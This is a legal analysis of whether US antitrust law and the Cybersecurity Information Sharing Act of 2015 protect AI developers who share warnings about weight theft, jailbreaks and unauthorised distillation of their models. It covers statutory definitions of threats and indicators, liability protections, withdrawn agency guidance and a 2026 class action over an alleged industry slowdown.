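# Legal definitions of cyber incidents and safe harbours for information sharing among AI developers

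## Why AI developers need legal cover to share security information

Companies that build large AI models face many of the same attackers, and an attacker blocked by one company can try the next. Other American industries have long dealt with this problem by sharing warnings, often through sector bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. Sharing warnings is legally risky because agreements between rivals attract scrutiny under competition law (antitrust law in the US), and the people named in a warning can sue the sender.

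A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields defined conduct from liability if stated conditions are met. In the United States, the main safe harbour for sharing security warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). Its protection is limited by its definitions of a threat, an indicator of a threat and a defensive measure. Congress wrote those definitions with attacks on computer networks in mind, and lawyers disagree about how well they fit attacks on AI models. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the collaboration bill), which would create a separate protection for sharing information about AI security risks.

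### A warning from one developer to another

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights secret and sell access through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Some attackers try to steal the weights. Others work through the public interface. They may use a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Distillation is common and often harmless, but people in the industry call it adversarial when the copied model's owner has not given permission.

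Suppose that a developer's security team finds a few thousand accounts, opened under false names, that send its model coordinated streams of questions through the API. The pattern suggests that somebody is collecting the answers to train a competing model, and the team suspects that the same people hold accounts with a rival developer. It wants to warn the rival that afternoon. The case is close to real ones: according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information in 2026 that pointed to industrial-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories. The same article repeats a list, drawn up by the think tank Center for a New American Security, of what American companies could usefully tell each other: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a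 text. Two companies can compare fingerprints to see whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the prompt itself.)

Before an AI developer warns a rival about attempts to copy models, its lawyers will want to know what else the warning would reveal. The account details belong to customers, a few of whom may be innocent. Traffic figures may show how much a large customer buys. The rival may learn from a description of the attackers' targets which abilities the sender values most, or what an unreleased model can do. The lawyers must also consider the reply, since the rival may propose that both companies close the accounts, require identity documents from new customers, or delay their next models until the copying stops. A lawyer who would approve the warning in ten minutes might need weeks to review a proposal to delay models.

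Some evidence suggests that this caution changes what companies do. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which several large developers share security information. He testified in 2026 that its members had been conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. He gave antitrust concerns as the reason. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries. These accounts come from people with a stake in the matter, and the article was written by people who work through the Law Reform Institute, which gave the collaboration bill's sponsors input on its text. The article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalry keep the companies apart, so the law does not explain all of their silence.

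### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The offence requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to block an account or delay a model does not violate section 1, but two developers that agree to do so might. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) illustrates the distinction with OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Stopping could count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting presumably needs the other project's consent, which would create an agreement.

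A single unprompted warning is less likely to count as an agreement, at least until the recipient answers. A standing arrangement to exchange warnings is plainly an agreement, so its legal risk depends on how a court would judge it.

Courts use two standards in antitrust cases. They hold some conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, illegal per se, which means the plaintiff need not prove that it harmed competition and the defendant cannot excuse it with a good reason. They examine most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, typically analyze exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, they are mainly concerned with information that helps rivals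 coordinate, especially prices, costs, output and business plans. They are more concerned about current and future figures than historical ones, because a company that knows what its competitor will charge next month can match the price without negotiating.

By that measure, most of the warning in the example is harmless, because companies can't use an internet address or the fingerprint of a prompt to fix prices. The customer's purchase volumes and the hints about an unreleased model are riskier to share, and the usual advice would be to remove them before sending the warning.

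Joint action is harder to defend legally than sharing information. If copyists could get what they need from any one of several comparable models, developers might well slow the copying by agreeing to limit the release of all their strongest models. But that agreement could resemble a restriction of output, which Just Security describes as potentially illegal per se. An agreement to refuse the same customers raises a similar difficulty. When the Justice Department approved exchanges of information about the Year 2000 computer problem in 1998, it said it would be concerned if companies used the repair work as a cover for exchanging prices or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers.

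A safety motive helps companies defend themselves under antitrust law, but less than one would expect. Under the rule of reason, courts examine an agreement's effects on competition, and a good purpose counts mainly as evidence that the parties are not colluding. If the agreement does harm competition, courts may be unable to weigh public safety against that harm. One antitrust specialist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the Supreme Court had arguably ruled out such balancing in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, a professional society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of low-priced engineering, and the Court refused to consider this as a defence.

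### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring civil antitrust cases and, for the clearest offences, criminal ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair methods of competition under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states also have their own antitrust statutes. Company lawyers worry at least as much about private plaintiffs, because the Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation recover three times the damage (treble damages) plus legal fees.

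A case from September 2026 shows how quickly such a suit can follow. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed it the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed nationwide class action in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call an agreement to slow down, though not to any company doing so on its own. They argue that such an agreement makes a paid subscription worth less, and they trace the alleged coordination to a public statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July.

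The complaint's allegations are unproven, and they concern a slowdown, not warnings of attacks, which are much easier to defend. But the plaintiffs based the complaint on an essay, some social media posts and an open letter, so a lawyer who has read it will be wary of a private message channel between the same companies.

Developers who share security information also face legal risks beyond antitrust. Federal communications privacy statutes restrict when certain service providers may intercept or disclose their customers' messages, and prompts may count as messages. A contract with a business customer may promise confidentiality without an exception for security warnings. If a developer carelessly passes on inaccurate data and a rival cuts off an innocent company as a result, that company may sue for negligence, and also for defamation if the warning accused it of theft. A rule that covered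 only antitrust would leave developers exposed to all of these claims.

### What kinds of protection exist, and whom they bind

Agency guidance is the weakest form of legal cover and the easiest to obtain. The Justice Department and the FTC publish how they analyse a type of conduct, and companies infer that they will not face a federal case if they stay within the guidance. It does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and courts need not follow it. The agencies can also withdraw it at any time.

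A company or group can also ask the agencies to review a specific plan in advance. The Justice Department responds with a business review letter stating its present enforcement intentions, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. These responses are more specific than general guidance, but like that guidance, they don't prevent private lawsuits, even over a plan the Justice Department has cleared. Just Security reports that both procedures often take months, which is too slow to help a security team with an attack in progress.

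That objection is strongest for improvised cooperation. The organisers of a standing programme can ask once, before any incident, and rely on the answer for years. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body for the energy industry, asked the Justice Department about a programme to exchange best practices and information on vulnerabilities, and eventually perhaps data on attacks as they happened. The department replied that it did not intend to bring a case, provided that participants kept to security matters and avoided prices, purchasing and future products. Miller argues more broadly, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that several existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

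An affirmative defence has more force because Congress writes it into statute, and courts must apply it against any plaintiff the statute covers. But the defendant has to raise and prove it, so a company may go through much of a lawsuit, and hand over internal messages, before the defence protects it. The collaboration bill provides an affirmative defence.

A statutory exemption provides that the conduct it covers is not a violation. A bar on suits requires courts to dismiss a class of claims, and it can extend beyond antitrust to privacy or negligence. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an exemption for antitrust and a bar for other claims. Under either protection, a company's lawyers still have to decide whether a given message meets the statutory definition, and where that definition is vague, much of the legal uncertainty remains.

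The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research partial protection from antitrust liability. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks that well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify, though the statute excludes agreements that restrict output. The limit on damages also requires notifying the government of a formal venture, so it would not cover two engineers informally comparing notes on an attack.

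### From the 2014 statement to the 2015 Act

The same argument arose over network security a decade earlier. Companies withheld warnings because their lawyers had advised that sharing information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. On 10 April 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission responded in a joint policy statement that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

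The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave three reasons why properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies virtually always share the data to protect networks. The data is technical, such as the signature of a piece of malware or the source address of an attack that floods a server with traffic. Sharing it also seemed unlikely to raise prices or reduce output, quality, service or innovation. Bill Baer, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, called the legality of such sharing an "antitrust no-brainer", as quoted in the National Law Review's *DOJ and FTC Opine on Information Sharing* (2014).

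The statement offered less assurance than the slogan suggested. The agencies said their analysis depended heavily on the facts of each case, and they could point to only one cybersecurity arrangement that the Justice Department had reviewed, the electricity institute's programme of 2000. They also reserved the right to act against anyone who used sharing as a cover for limiting competition.

Law firms noted the limits of the FTC and DOJ's 2014 antitrust policy statement within days. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the agencies had provided no safe harbour or protection from liability, and that the need for these was a main reason companies had been supporting legislation. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, added that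 the statement did not change liability under privacy laws.

Congress passed the Act in December 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement, and its antitrust provisions largely wrote their view into law. Just Security concedes that the Act may not have changed what antitrust law allowed by very much, but argues that it was valuable because it made the limits clear. That seems right, and it matters in the present dispute because a company with a strong case under the rule of reason can still decide not to share information, to avoid spending three years proving that case.

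### The withdrawn guidelines

Since then the agencies have withdrawn some of their general guidance. For many years companies relied on a safe harbour for information exchanges in the agencies' health-care policy statements, and lawyers applied that safe harbour well beyond health care. The agencies withdrew the old information-sharing safe harbours in 2023, as JD Supra's *Back to the Antitrust Basics* recounts. On 11 December 2024 they also withdrew the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, issued in 2000, which explained in general terms how they judge joint projects between rivals. The FTC approved that withdrawal by three votes to two, along party lines.

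One reason the Department of Justice gave for withdrawing the guidelines was that they relied on older policy documents no longer in effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies also found that the guidelines failed to account for technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. The agencies advised businesses to read the statutes and case law instead.

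The withdrawal weakened the 2014 statement, although it changed no statute and overruled no court decision. The agencies had taken the statement's general framework from the 2000 guidelines, which they quoted at length, and had also cited the health-care statements. A lawyer who relies on the 2014 statement today must therefore account for the fact that the same agencies have since withdrawn its main sources.

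In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into replacement guidance, with comments due by 24 April. They named information and data sharing among the possible topics. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the withdrawal, said it had left millions of businesses "in the dark". RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott were among the respondents who asked for guidance on AI security.

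In July 2026 the agencies were still working on the update, and several antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted the safe harbours for information sharing restored. When the Chamber asked its panel in November about safety cooperation between AI companies, the most common answer was that the companies needed no exemption but would welcome guidance. One member hoped the agencies would respond promptly to requests for review letters and advisory opinions.

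## What US law counts as a cyber incident, a threat and a threat indicator

The 2015 Act mainly protects companies that exchange cyber threat indicators, which describe an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures, which help to stop an attack. Congress first defined these terms in that Act, at section 1501 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. In December 2022 it moved most of the definitions to section 650, part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and section 1501 now refers to that section. The current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* keeps the 2015 wording of "cybersecurity threat" and "cyber threat indicator".

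Because of the move, the definitions will stay in the code if the 2015 Act's protections lapse, but the safe harbour that relies on them will end. The Act is temporary, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap keeps its protections in place until 11 December 2026.

### A warning does not require an incident

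A company can share a warning under the 2015 Act before a break-in occurs. Federal law defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. Protection for sharing depends on whether the information is necessary to describe a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability, not on whether there has been an incident.

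Suppose a software publisher discovers that customers can read each other's invoices by changing one number in a web address. If nobody has done so, there has been no incident, but the flaw is still a security vulnerability, and the publisher can describe it to other companies that use the same code. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the similar example of a publisher sharing a vulnerability it found in its own software.

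A failed intrusion can also be a cybersecurity threat. Suppose someone tries thousands of stolen passwords on a company's login page and none of them works. The attempts probably don't count as an incident, although a lawyer could argue that they "imminently" jeopardised the system. They are a cybersecurity threat either way, because that definition covers actions that may lead to harm, and the company can share the internet addresses they came from. The two departments give comparable examples: a pattern of unauthorised attempts to log in to an industrial control system, and malware that hasn't yet run when a manufacturer finds it on its network.

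The 2015 Act makes little use of the word "incident", which appears in one category of indicator covering the harm an incident caused or could cause. An older edition of the U.S. Code shows that the Act did not originally define "incident". The term matters far more in the federal rules that require companies to report incidents above a certain severity.

### The elements of a cybersecurity threat

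A cybersecurity threat is an action "on or through an information system" that "may result in" an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or of the information on it.

Someone must first take an action, such as sending an email with malware attached. A flaw that nobody has touched is not an action, though it may well be a security vulnerability.

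The action must also involve an information system. The 2015 Act takes this term from an older statute on federal paperwork, which defines it roughly as a set of resources organised to collect, process, use or share information. Congress added industrial control systems, such as the controllers that run machinery in a power plant. Logging in to a company's server with a stolen password meets this element. An employee who tells a competitor a trade secret in person also damages confidentiality, but his action doesn't meet the element because it involves no information system.

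The words "may result in" set a low threshold. An action needs only a possible connection to a harmful effort, and the effort need not succeed. A stranger who scans a website for missing security updates meets the threshold, because such scans often come before a break-in, but a customer who mistypes her own password does not, because nothing suggests that an attack will follow. In the speech *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bill*, Senator Al Franken (2015) told the Senate that this was the lowest possible standard. He feared that companies would share personal information where no real threat existed, and that defenders would have more irrelevant information to search through. His amendment, which more than 30 civil society organisations supported, would have required an action "reasonably likely" to result in a harmful effort. Congress kept the looser wording, which helps security teams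 that have to decide quickly with little evidence.

The effort must be unauthorised. A criminal who encrypts a hospital's files for ransom meets this element, but a security firm that the hospital has hired to attempt the same thing does not. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the committee's report on the bill, gives heavy bandwidth use that happens to cause problems for others as another example of authorised activity. Congress did not define "unauthorized", so it is unclear whether someone with a valid account exceeds his authority only when he gets past a technical barrier, or also when he breaks a written rule.

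Finally, the effort must be one that would damage a system or its information. The 2015 Act does not define the qualities it protects, but three of them are standard terms in computer security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print of H.R. 3523* (2012), part of an earlier bill, defined availability as timely and reliable access, integrity as protection against improper modification or destruction, and confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, including those that protect proprietary information. A flood of traffic that takes a newspaper's website offline damages its availability. A fraudulent email that simply asks a pensioner for money does not affect the security of her computer or the information on it, even if she loses a lot.

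### Vulnerabilities and security controls

A security vulnerability is any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help somebody defeat a security control. Security controls include management and operational controls as well as technical ones. A help desk that resets passwords without checking who is calling therefore has a vulnerability, even if all its software works as designed.

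This gives companies a second route to protection. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice point out that a vulnerability, unlike a threat, does not require an adverse impact on a system. It also does not require an attacker, so a company that finds a weakness need not show that anyone intends to exploit it.

### Protected speech and broken terms of service

Congress excluded two kinds of conduct from the definition of a threat. One is any action that the First Amendment protects, mainly speech. The exclusion is needed because "may result in" is so broad. A journalist who publishes an online article about a flaw in a bank's website has acted through an information system, and the article may prompt a reader to attempt a break-in. Without the exclusion, the bank could treat the article as a threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said the exclusion does not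 protect hackers who commit crimes such as stealing information or destroying property.

The other exclusion covers an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licensing agreement. A person who joins a social network under a false name, against its rules, and then just chats with friends has only violated its terms. If he uses the account to send malware, he has also attacked other people's computers. The committee explained that many terms of service prohibit conduct that meets the definition of a threat, and that such conduct remains a threat because it is not "solely" a violation.

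The committee did not explain why the bill needed this exclusion. The most likely reason is a dispute over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Some people argued that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had lost authorisation and so committed a crime.

That dispute affected an earlier information-sharing bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA). In April 2012 its sponsors narrowed the definition of a threat by replacing a reference to the theft of intellectual property with one to efforts to gain "unauthorized access". Techdirt's *New Draft Of CISPA Announced* welcomed the change but warned that the new phrase would be very dangerous if it included violations of terms of service, as some had claimed the hacking statute did. The article cited, as partial reassurance,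 a federal appeals court ruling from a few days earlier, *United States v. Nosal*, which held that the statute did not make it a crime merely to break an employer's or website's rules on how to use information.

Later that month Representative Bob Goodlatte offered an amendment that, according to the summary in the Congressional Record (2012), narrowed the bill's definitions. He told the House that it came out of long discussions with privacy and civil liberties groups, and that earlier wording could have covered conduct the sponsors had not meant to include, such as access that only violated terms of service. The bill never became law, but much of his exclusion for such access reappeared in the 2015 Act.

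Goodlatte's earlier text excluded efforts to gain access that solely involve violations of consumer terms "and do not otherwise constitute unauthorized access". The 2015 Act omits the final clause, and lawyers can read the remaining words in two ways.

The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, like the Senate committee, take the exclusion to cover only violations that "do not otherwise meet the definition of a cybersecurity threat". But on this reading the exclusion removes nothing, because conduct that does not meet the definition was never a threat. Courts generally try to avoid reading a clause as redundant. A person suing over a shared warning could therefore argue that the exclusion is broader, and that an action is not a threat if breaking a term of service is the only thing that makes it unauthorised.

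Suppose a website lets account holders look up records one at a time, and its terms forbid automated downloading. A user writes a program that copies the whole collection, using his own password and bypassing no technical barrier. The departments would presumably ask whether this was an unauthorised effort to harm confidentiality, and treat it as a threat if so. Under the stronger reading, his conduct falls outside the definition because only the terms of service prohibited it. The committee's report favours the departments' reading, but it does not discuss a case where only the terms prohibit the conduct.

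Congress did not define "consumer," which adds to the uncertainty because many online services have one contract for individuals and another for businesses. A violation of a purely commercial contract seems to fall outside the exclusion, though a court would have to decide which contracts are commercial. These questions matter when somebody copies an AI model's abilities through its public interface.

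### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" something in one of eight categories. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give many examples, which fit the categories roughly as follows.

| Category in section 650 | Example |
|---|---|
| (A) Malicious reconnaissance: probing or watching a system to find its weaknesses | An internet address whose traffic appears to test whether a website lacks a recent security update |
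| (B) A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | A technique that gives unauthorised access to an industrial control system |
| (C) A security vulnerability, including unusual activity that suggests one | An irregular response from one model of industrial controller, which several companies have noticed |
| (D) A method of getting a legitimate user to let an attacker in unwittingly | The sender's address, link and attachment in a phishing email |
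| (E) Malicious command and control: finding, entering or using a system remotely without permission | The addresses of servers that direct a network of hijacked computers |
| (F) The actual or potential harm from an incident | The types of engineering files that intruders copied |
| (G) Any other attribute of a threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it | The time at which unauthorised access occurred |
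| (H) Any combination of these | Internet addresses together with the unauthorised commands sent from them |

Category (G) covers any attribute of a threat that the other categories miss, which is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's description of the list as narrow and exhaustive. Franken reported that the Department of Homeland Security had called the definition "expansive". He proposed deleting "potential" harm from category (F), since almost any file could be evidence of harm that might happen. He also objected to the legal test in category (G), because privacy laws restrict the disclosure of information, such as a customer's messages, and have no rules about disclosing "attributes" of threats. He wanted companies to ask whether the law allowed them to share the information itself. Congress made neither change, so a cautious lawyer will try to fit a warning into one of the specific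 categories before relying on (G).

Categories (B) to (E) do not mention a cybersecurity threat, and the exclusion for terms of service applies only to threats. A description of a method for defeating a security control can therefore be an indicator even if the person who used the method only broke a consumer contract. This argument is less useful against an antitrust claim, because Congress tied the antitrust exemption to help with a cybersecurity threat and did not mention vulnerabilities in it.

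### How much information is "necessary"

The word "necessary" limits how much a company can put in a warning. A company that finds malware on an employee's computer can share the malware and the address it connects to. It probably cannot share the whole hard drive, which also contains letters, photographs and payroll files. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice use the hard drive as an example and apply the same limit to the bulk sharing of network logs. The company should extract and send only the indicators.

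"Necessary" information can include more than the bare minimum, because the departments accept that a recipient may need context to understand a warning. A company that reports strange logins can include examples of the same user's normal logins. A description of how a system ran before an attack may also be necessary to explain how the attacker got in.

The departments say that a phishing email's sender address, subject line, links and attachments typically count as threat indicators. The recipients' names usually do not, and a company should describe the targets by category, such as "senior management", when that is enough. If an attacker takes over one employee's account at a large corporation and uses it to send phishing emails to outsiders, other companies need the account's exact address because they cannot block every message from that corporation. In each example, the amount of detail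 depends on what whoever receives the information needs to detect or stop the attack.

The same approach can justify naming a company that has suffered an attack. A security firm that finds malicious code in a supplier's product may need to name the supplier so that the supplier's customers know to check their systems.

A House bill, the *National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act of 2015*, limited indicators to "technical information". The enacted 2015 Act refers only to "information", so a plain description of how an attacker deceives help-desk staff can qualify, even though it contains no code or network data. Under this broader wording, the word "necessary" has to exclude material that the bill would have ruled out automatically, such as customer records and business plans. The Act does not define "necessary", and in other statutes American courts have read it to mean anything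 from indispensable to merely useful.

### Defensive measures and other people's systems

A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or other measure, "applied to an information system" or to information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Examples include a firewall rule that blocks malicious traffic and a signature (a pattern that security software can search for) that identifies emails from a particular phishing campaign. A lawsuit against an attacker is not a defensive measure, even if it might prevent further attacks, because it is not applied to an information system. Companies can also share defensive measures, for example by sending a signature to others that face the same campaign.

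The definition of a defensive measure excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system, or information on a system, that belongs to somebody who has not consented. If a company finds its stolen files on an attacker's server, guesses the password and deletes them, its action is not a defensive measure. The unauthorised access alone would exclude it, even if the company deleted nothing. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice state that the 2015 Act does not permit companies to "hack back".

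The draft that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent to the full Senate did not list unauthorised access in the exclusion, although the committee wrote in its April 2015 report that it did not intend to allow such access. Congress added unauthorised access to the exclusion before the bill became law.

Measures with smaller side effects still fall within the definition. For example, if a company blocks an internet address that an attacker shares with a small business, the business's staff may be unable to reach the company's website for a day. The committee recognised that defences on one network can affect others, and it intended the definition to include measures that cause less than substantial harm, whether or not the company foresaw the harm. Congress did not specify how much harm counts as substantial.

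### The purpose of sharing

Sharing a threat indicator is protected only if the company does it for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability. The definition refers to "an" information system, so a company that warns a competitor to protect the competitor's system has a qualifying purpose.

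The Senate committee's draft allowed companies to share indicators for any purpose the Act permitted. The bill's managers later limited sharing to cybersecurity purposes, a change that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2015) and its industry coalition called prudent.

Companies have particular reason to be careful when sharing information about competitors. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give the example of a company that promotes its own product by telling people that a rival supplier has suffered an attack. The rival's name might be an indicator in other circumstances, but this company lacks a cybersecurity purpose. The departments would also look at who receives the information. Telling the rival's customers, who can check their systems, is easier to justify than telling the public.

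A company often has mixed motives for sharing a warning. It may want to protect a competitor's users and also hope to hurt an attacker who sells a rival product. The definition refers to "the purpose" of protecting a system but does not require that to be the only purpose, so a secondary commercial benefit should not automatically remove legal protection. A plaintiff would probably still cite any internal message that mentioned such a benefit.

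### Who has interpreted the definitions

No court appears to have ruled on what counts as a cybersecurity threat or a cyber threat indicator under the 2015 Act. The two departments' 42-page guidance cites no decision on either question. One likely reason for the lack of rulings is that companies usually send warnings in confidence, so the people who might sue over them seldom find out.

Lawyers therefore work mainly from the text of the 2015 Act. The guidance is the most detailed official reading of it, but the departments wrote it mostly for companies that share information with the government, and they acknowledge that it does not have the force of law. The Senate committee's report is evidence of what Congress meant, though it describes a draft that the Senate later amended. A company that misjudges a definition when it shares information loses the Act's protection and has to defend the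 disclosure under antitrust, privacy and contract law, though the sharing does not itself violate the Act.

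## What the 2015 Act protects, and on what conditions

The definitions determine what information a company can share under the 2015 Act. Congress wrote several protections that cover different conduct, so whether a court must dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing depends on how the company shared the information and what the plaintiff is suing over. For instance, a developer that sends engineers to help a rival after a break-in has an antitrust exemption, but no special protection if the engineers delete the wrong files.

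### Permission to monitor, defend and share

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* (section 1503) lets companies monitor information systems, operate defensive measures, and exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, all for a cybersecurity purpose. A company can monitor its own systems and any information that passes through them. To monitor another organisation's system, it needs that organisation's authorisation and written consent. It also needs written consent to operate a defensive measure there, and the measure must protect the other organisation's rights or property. Companies can exchange indicators with each other, universities, state governments, and the federal government.

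Congress granted these permissions "notwithstanding any other provision of law". DWT's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that companies may therefore do these things even if another federal, state or local law would prohibit them. Section 1507 (U.S. Code, *Construction and preemption*) adds that the Act supersedes any state law that restricts an activity the Act authorises.

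This override has become more valuable since 2015. DWT counts 22 states that have since passed general privacy laws, and these define personal data broadly enough to include internet addresses. Without the override, a company might have to work out which states' laws applied to the people using 500 suspicious addresses before it could send the list to a rival.

### The conditions

A company must check each indicator for personal information not directly related to a cybersecurity threat, and remove what it finds before sharing. It can have an employee review the indicator or use software configured to do the same. For example, if a payroll clerk's home telephone number appears in a phishing email she received, the company should delete the number before sharing details of the email.

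This duty covers only information that the company knows to be personal when it shares it. A company whose reviewer misses a customer's name in a long log file has probably still met the condition, but one that skipped the review has not. Congress applied the duty to indicators and did not mention defensive measures in that clause. A careful company will check both, because a rule for blocking an attacker usually contains addresses or account names that are themselves indicators.

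Both the sender and the recipient must use a security control, such as an encrypted channel that only their security teams can open, to keep outsiders from obtaining the information. Otherwise, an attacker could obtain the description of an unrepaired flaw and use it to exploit that flaw.

The recipient must also obey any lawful restriction that the sender attaches, such as a ban on passing the warning to anyone else. It can use the information to monitor and defend its own systems, but any other use must serve a cybersecurity purpose. For example, its sales team could not use a rival's warning to approach the rival's customers.

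### The bar on lawsuits

Section 1505, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), bars lawsuits against private entities over system monitoring, or over sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures, if the activity complies with the Act. Courts must "promptly" dismiss such suits. The protection extends beyond antitrust to claims that a company's warning was defamatory, careless or a breach of privacy.

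Prompt dismissal saves the company most of the cost of a lawsuit, but the judge must first accept that the message was an indicator and that the company met the conditions. If the plaintiff plausibly alleges that the company knew it was sending unrelated personal information, the case may last long enough for the plaintiff to demand the company's internal emails.

The bar on liability in section 1505 mentions only monitoring and sharing, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) includes "implementing protective actions" among the activities for which companies have liability protection. A company that blocks an innocent customer while defending its own network must therefore rely on its permission under section 1503 and on ordinary legal defences. The permission is a strong argument, but the Act does not require courts to dismiss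 those cases promptly.

The Act creates no duty to share information, warn anyone or act on a warning. But it does not remove duties under other laws, so a bank that ignored a precise warning could still face an ordinary negligence claim from customers who lost money.

### The antitrust exemption

Under section 1503(e), private entities do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also covers "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation of a cybersecurity threat".

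Congress did not define "assistance", which ordinarily covers much more than information. One company could analyse malware for another, lend it staff or spare servers, or help it rebuild a damaged network. Since the exemption does not mention vulnerabilities, it may not cover a joint project to find flaws that nobody has tried to exploit.

The Act protects assistance less than information sharing. In an antitrust suit over an exchange of indicators, the companies can rely on both the antitrust exemption and the bar on lawsuits. In an antitrust suit over borrowed staff, they can rely only on the exemption. In a negligence suit over the borrowed staff's work, the exemption doesn't apply, and the bar covers only monitoring the staff carried out with proper consent.

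### Sharing with the government

When a company sends indicators to a federal agency rather than a rival, a journalist might request them under freedom of information law, or a regulator might use them to impose a fine. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code addresses these risks, but most of its protections apply only to information that companies give the government.

| Question | Sharing with another company | Sharing with the federal government |
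|---|---|---|
| Must courts dismiss suits over the sharing? | Yes, if the company meets the Act's conditions | Yes, but the company must also use an approved channel |
| Does sharing waive legal privilege or trade secret protection? | The Act offers no special protection | No |
| Can the public request the information? | Public-records laws generally do not apply to private companies | Agencies must withhold it |
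| Can regulators use it against a company's lawful activities? | The Act has no general rule against this | No, though it can inform cybersecurity regulations |
| What limits later use? | The sender's restrictions, the Act's conditions and other laws | The Act's list of permitted government uses |

The approved channel is normally the one run by the Department of Homeland Security, which accepts indicators by email, web form or automated transfer between computer systems. A company can also talk to its own regulator, or to another agency about a threat it has already reported. Reporting a suspected crime to the FBI remains lawful. But a company that emails new indicators only to an FBI agent may lose the bar on lawsuits, which depends on using the approved channel.

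The rule on privilege matters when lawyers have helped investigate an attack. Privilege normally keeps legal advice confidential, but a company usually loses it by showing the advice to outsiders. Giving an indicator to the government under the Act does not waive privilege. The Act does not provide the same protection when companies share with each other, so a company that sends a rival a malware signature risks losing privilege if it also sends its lawyers' report.

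### What the Act does not permit

Section 1507(e) limits the antitrust exemption. Companies cannot use the Act to justify fixing prices, dividing up a market, monopolising it or organising a boycott. They also cannot use it to justify exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

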